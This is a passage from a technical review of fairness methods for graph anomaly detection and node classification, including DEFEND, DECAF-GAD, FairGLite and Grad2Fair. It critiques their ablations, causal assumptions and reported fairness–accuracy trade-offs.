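The correlation penalty accounts for most of DEFEND's gain in fairness and most of its loss in accuracy. Without the penalty, DEFEND had parity gaps of 14 to 18 points, even though its encoder still separated group information from the rest of the representation. Removing the penalty also raised AUC-ROC by 12 points on Twitter and Credit. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for parity, particularly on Credit, where the full method is close to chance.

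Removing the split had almost the same effect as removing the penalty. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the split matters, but the penalty uses z_s, which comes from the split, so removing the split may also disable the penalty. A better test would apply the penalty to an ordinary autoencoder, using each person's recorded group. The adversary made a clear difference only on Twitter, where the parity gap without it varied by 7 points between runs.

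Adding edge errors to the score reduced accuracy to about chance on Twitter and Credit, which Chang and colleagues attribute to biased edges. But the parity gaps stayed small, as they would for a nearly random detector. The result therefore shows that these edge errors were uninformative, but it is weak evidence on whether they were biased.

Edges still influence the score because the encoder averages over neighbours for two rounds, so both z_x and z_s reflect a person's contacts. On Reddit, where the average user has over 100 neighbours, a user's own features count for little in these averages. Someone whose contacts mostly belong to the other group may get a z_s that points to that group, and the penalty would then count the person's error in the wrong group. Errors could balance between the predicted groups while people with many contacts in the other group still received the highest scores.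 Chang and colleagues did not report results by type of neighbourhood.

They acknowledge that the method may lose useful information when the sensitive attribute is closely related to other features, and that training against an adversary can be unstable.

### DECAF-GAD: a causal argument and an add-on

*Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* introduced DECAF-GAD in August 2025. DECAF-GAD modifies existing detectors that rebuild their input, such as DOMINANT, DONE and GADNR. The paper criticizes DEFEND for having no explicit model of how the sensitive attribute influences the data, so it starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

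In the diagram, the observed graph G has two sources, its content C and its environment E. The sensitive attribute S affects only E. Two hidden causes, U_c and U_e, also shape the content and the environment, and they alone determine whether an account is anomalous, Y:

S → E ← U_e → Y  and  S → E → G ← C ← U_c → Y

The paper proves that Y is independent of S given U_c and U_e. A detector with access to these causes could therefore identify anomalies without using the group.

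To approximate the hidden causes, the encoder's output is cut into two halves, z_c for the content and z_e for the environment, each with its own decoder. Training combines four loss terms:

- The reconstruction loss of the original detector.
- The average absolute cosine between z_c and z_e, which should make the two halves different.
- An adversarial loss from a network that tries to predict the group from z_c. (The published signs would make the encoder help this network, presumably a misprint.)
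- A counterfactual loss. The method flips everyone's sensitive attribute, runs the altered data through the same encoder, and penalises changes in the features rebuilt from z_e.

The cosine term is a weak test of separation. If z_c is (1, 0) for one group and (−1, 0) for the other, and z_e is (0, 1) and (0, −1) respectively, the cosine is zero for every account, yet each half fully reveals the group. Only the adversary would penalize this solution, and it takes only z_c as input.

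The designers tested DECAF-GAD on the planted-outlier graphs used in the earlier comparison of unmodified detectors. The table shows AUC-ROC and the opportunity gap before and after adding DECAF-GAD. The last column gives the gap that random mixing would produce at the same loss of AUC-ROC.

| Graph | Detector | AUC-ROC before | AUC-ROC after | Opportunity gap before | Opportunity gap after | Gap from random mixing |
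|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | DONE | 85.56 | 68.78 | 28.88 | 15.11 | 15.3 |
| Credit | DOMINANT | 59.15 | 53.27 | 12.75 | 4.90 | 4.6 |
| German | DOMINANT | 55.62 | 51.34 | 12.07 | 3.70 | 2.9 |
| German | DONE | 51.53 | 51.52 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 2.1 |
| German | GADNR | 55.31 | 59.46 | 11.20 | 15.95 | – |
| Bail | DOMINANT | 57.38 | 55.23 | 2.64 | 2.41 | 1.9 |
| Bail | DONE | 53.28 | 54.35 | 1.09 | 0.95 | – |
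| Bail | GADNR | 58.50 | 54.32 | 5.76 | 2.58 | 2.9 |

The DECAF-GAD paper describes its fairness gains as consistent, but the opportunity gap widened for GADNR on German. The largest improvement, for DONE on Credit, came with a fall in F1 from 73.33 to 41.11 percent. Wherever accuracy fell, the remaining gap is about what random mixing would give. On these graphs, DECAF-GAD therefore appears to reduce unfairness mainly by making the detectors less accurate.

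The results on the artificial graph are better. DOMINANT's AUC-ROC rose from 60.07 to 62.35 percent while its opportunity gap fell from 8.00 to 3.67 points, though the original gap varied by 8 points between runs. GADNR's AUC-ROC rose by 8 points and its opportunity gap did not change. Since this graph's edges hardly depend on the group, these results don't test whether the method deals with bias in the edges.

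The paper also reports that the weights on the three fairness terms in the loss correlated positively with both gaps over 100 trials on Bail. It concludes that all three terms improve fairness, but a larger gap is less fair, so a positive correlation would normally mean the opposite.

### Two weaknesses in the causal argument

The counterfactual loss changes the sensitive attribute but keeps every edge and all other features, so a person's friends, forums and credit history stay the same, even the parts that depend on the group. A model could bring this loss to zero by ignoring the attribute's column, but deleting that column on Reddit left VGOD's opportunity gap almost unchanged. The loss does not penalize a detector for using the other inputs. The adversary might remove some of the group information that arrives through the edges, but only from z_c.

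The proof of independence also concerns the hidden causes, while the detector uses z_c and z_e, which it computes from the observed graph. Two unrelated causes can become related once their common effect is known. Suppose 10 percent of accounts in both group 0 and group 1 are bots, and an account has many edges if it belongs to group 1 or is a bot. Among accounts with many edges, every member of group 0 is a bot, but only 10 percent of group 1 are. In the diagram, G is a common effect of S and the hidden causes, so a description computed from G can depend on the group even if the diagram is correct.

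The diagram implies that anomalies are equally common in every group, which is a stronger assumption than the lemma suggests. Both paths between S and Y pass through a common effect, so they are closed even when the hidden causes are unknown. The assumption is reasonable for outliers planted at random but does not fit Reddit and Twitter, where misinformation and political leaning are strongly associated. The DECAF-GAD paper does not test the method on those graphs or compare it with DEFEND.

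### When the platform does not know people's groups

DEFEND and DECAF-GAD both need demographic group data for training, but many platforms lack it because some people decline to disclose their gender or ethnicity and privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Researchers have developed several methods for incomplete or missing group data, but all of them are for classifying labelled nodes.

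*Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGLite, which first trains a graph network to predict the missing groups from the known ones. It then learns node descriptions with a penalty on differences in their distribution between groups, and gives more weight to people whose predicted group is more certain. The researchers hid the groups of a random 40 percent of the training and validation nodes. On Pokec-n, FairGLite was as accurate as a plain graph convolutional network (68.9 percent) and reduced the parity gap from 8.4 to 2.3 points. On Credit, the gap fell from 11.7 to 3.5 points and accuracy fell from 78.1 to 74.3 percent.

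Hiding groups at random is an easy test, because disadvantaged people may be less willing to disclose theirs, as the researchers note. The confidence weights could also weaken protection for people with many contacts in the other group. A network that predicts groups from neighbours will often be unsure or confidently wrong about these people. If it is unsure, they get less weight in the penalty, and if it is confidently wrong, they are counted in the wrong group.

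*Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023; published in 2026 by the machine learning conference ICLR) examines what happens when group labels are not missing at random. In its small example of credit decisions, the parity gap among people whose gender is known is 0.25. Giving everyone else the gender of most of their neighbours results in a gap of 0.09, but other possible assignments result in gaps as large as 0.47. A model trained on the first assignment would have little bias to correct, although the real bias could be large.

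They also simulated an adversary who hides the group membership of people with few connections, since graph networks tend to make more mistakes about them. When fewer than half of the group memberships were known, using a standard network to fill in the rest consistently underestimated the bias in the data. The same pattern of missing data can arise without an adversary, because people with few connections may have incomplete profiles.

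Better Fair than Sorry trains three networks together. The first fills in missing group labels with the plausible values that make fairness hardest to achieve. The second predicts the group from the classifier's output. The third is the classifier, which is trained to be accurate while keeping the second from predicting the group. The classifier is therefore trained for the worst case, and the method rarely underestimated bias in the paper's tests.

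Wang, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* that a model which infers groups while minimising the gap between them can shrink the gap without becoming fairer, by moving people from one inferred group to the other. Their method, FGLISA, splits each description into a group-related and an unrelated part, as DEFEND does. It measures dependence by the largest correlation possible between a function of one part and a function of the other. This is zero only if the parts are independent, so it would detect the leak that DECAF-GAD's cosine misses.

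*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reweights training nodes without guessing their groups. It builds on the observation that, among misclassified nodes, the size of the gradient often differs between groups. The gradient here measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in a node's features. The method first trains a deliberately biased model on the examples that are easiest for it to learn. It then trains a new model in which each node that the first model misclassified gets a weight of 1 + λk, where k runs from 0 for the smallest gradient to 1 for the largest. With λ = 20, misclassified nodes with the largest gradient count 21 times as much as correctly classified ones.

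With a graph convolutional network, Grad2Fair reduced the parity gap from 11.93 to 4.73 points on Credit and from 2.81 to 0.86 points on Pokec-n, though the Credit result varied by 4.63 points between runs. The researchers left out the first stage on both graphs because it did not help there. The signal is also sometimes absent, as on Pokec-z, where the gradients of the two groups overlapped completely before the biased training.

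None of these four papers presents a method for unsupervised anomaly detection, and Grad2Fair would be the hardest to adapt. Both fields use the Credit graph, but the classifiers train on labels for half of the borrowers, which an unsupervised detector does not have. Without labels, a detector cannot identify the nodes it has misclassified. The nearest substitute would be to give more weight to accounts that it rebuilds badly. These include the anomalies, so the detector would learn to rebuild them well and they would no longer stand out.

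DEFEND should be easier to adapt when a platform knows the groups of only some people. It uses recorded groups only to train z_s, and its second stage works with z_s alone, so the platform could train on the people whose groups it knows and let the encoder predict the groups of the rest. This version would have the problem that Lina and Silva describe. If the people with unrecorded groups are mostly those with few contacts, the predicted groups will be least reliable for them, and the measured gap may be smaller than the real one.
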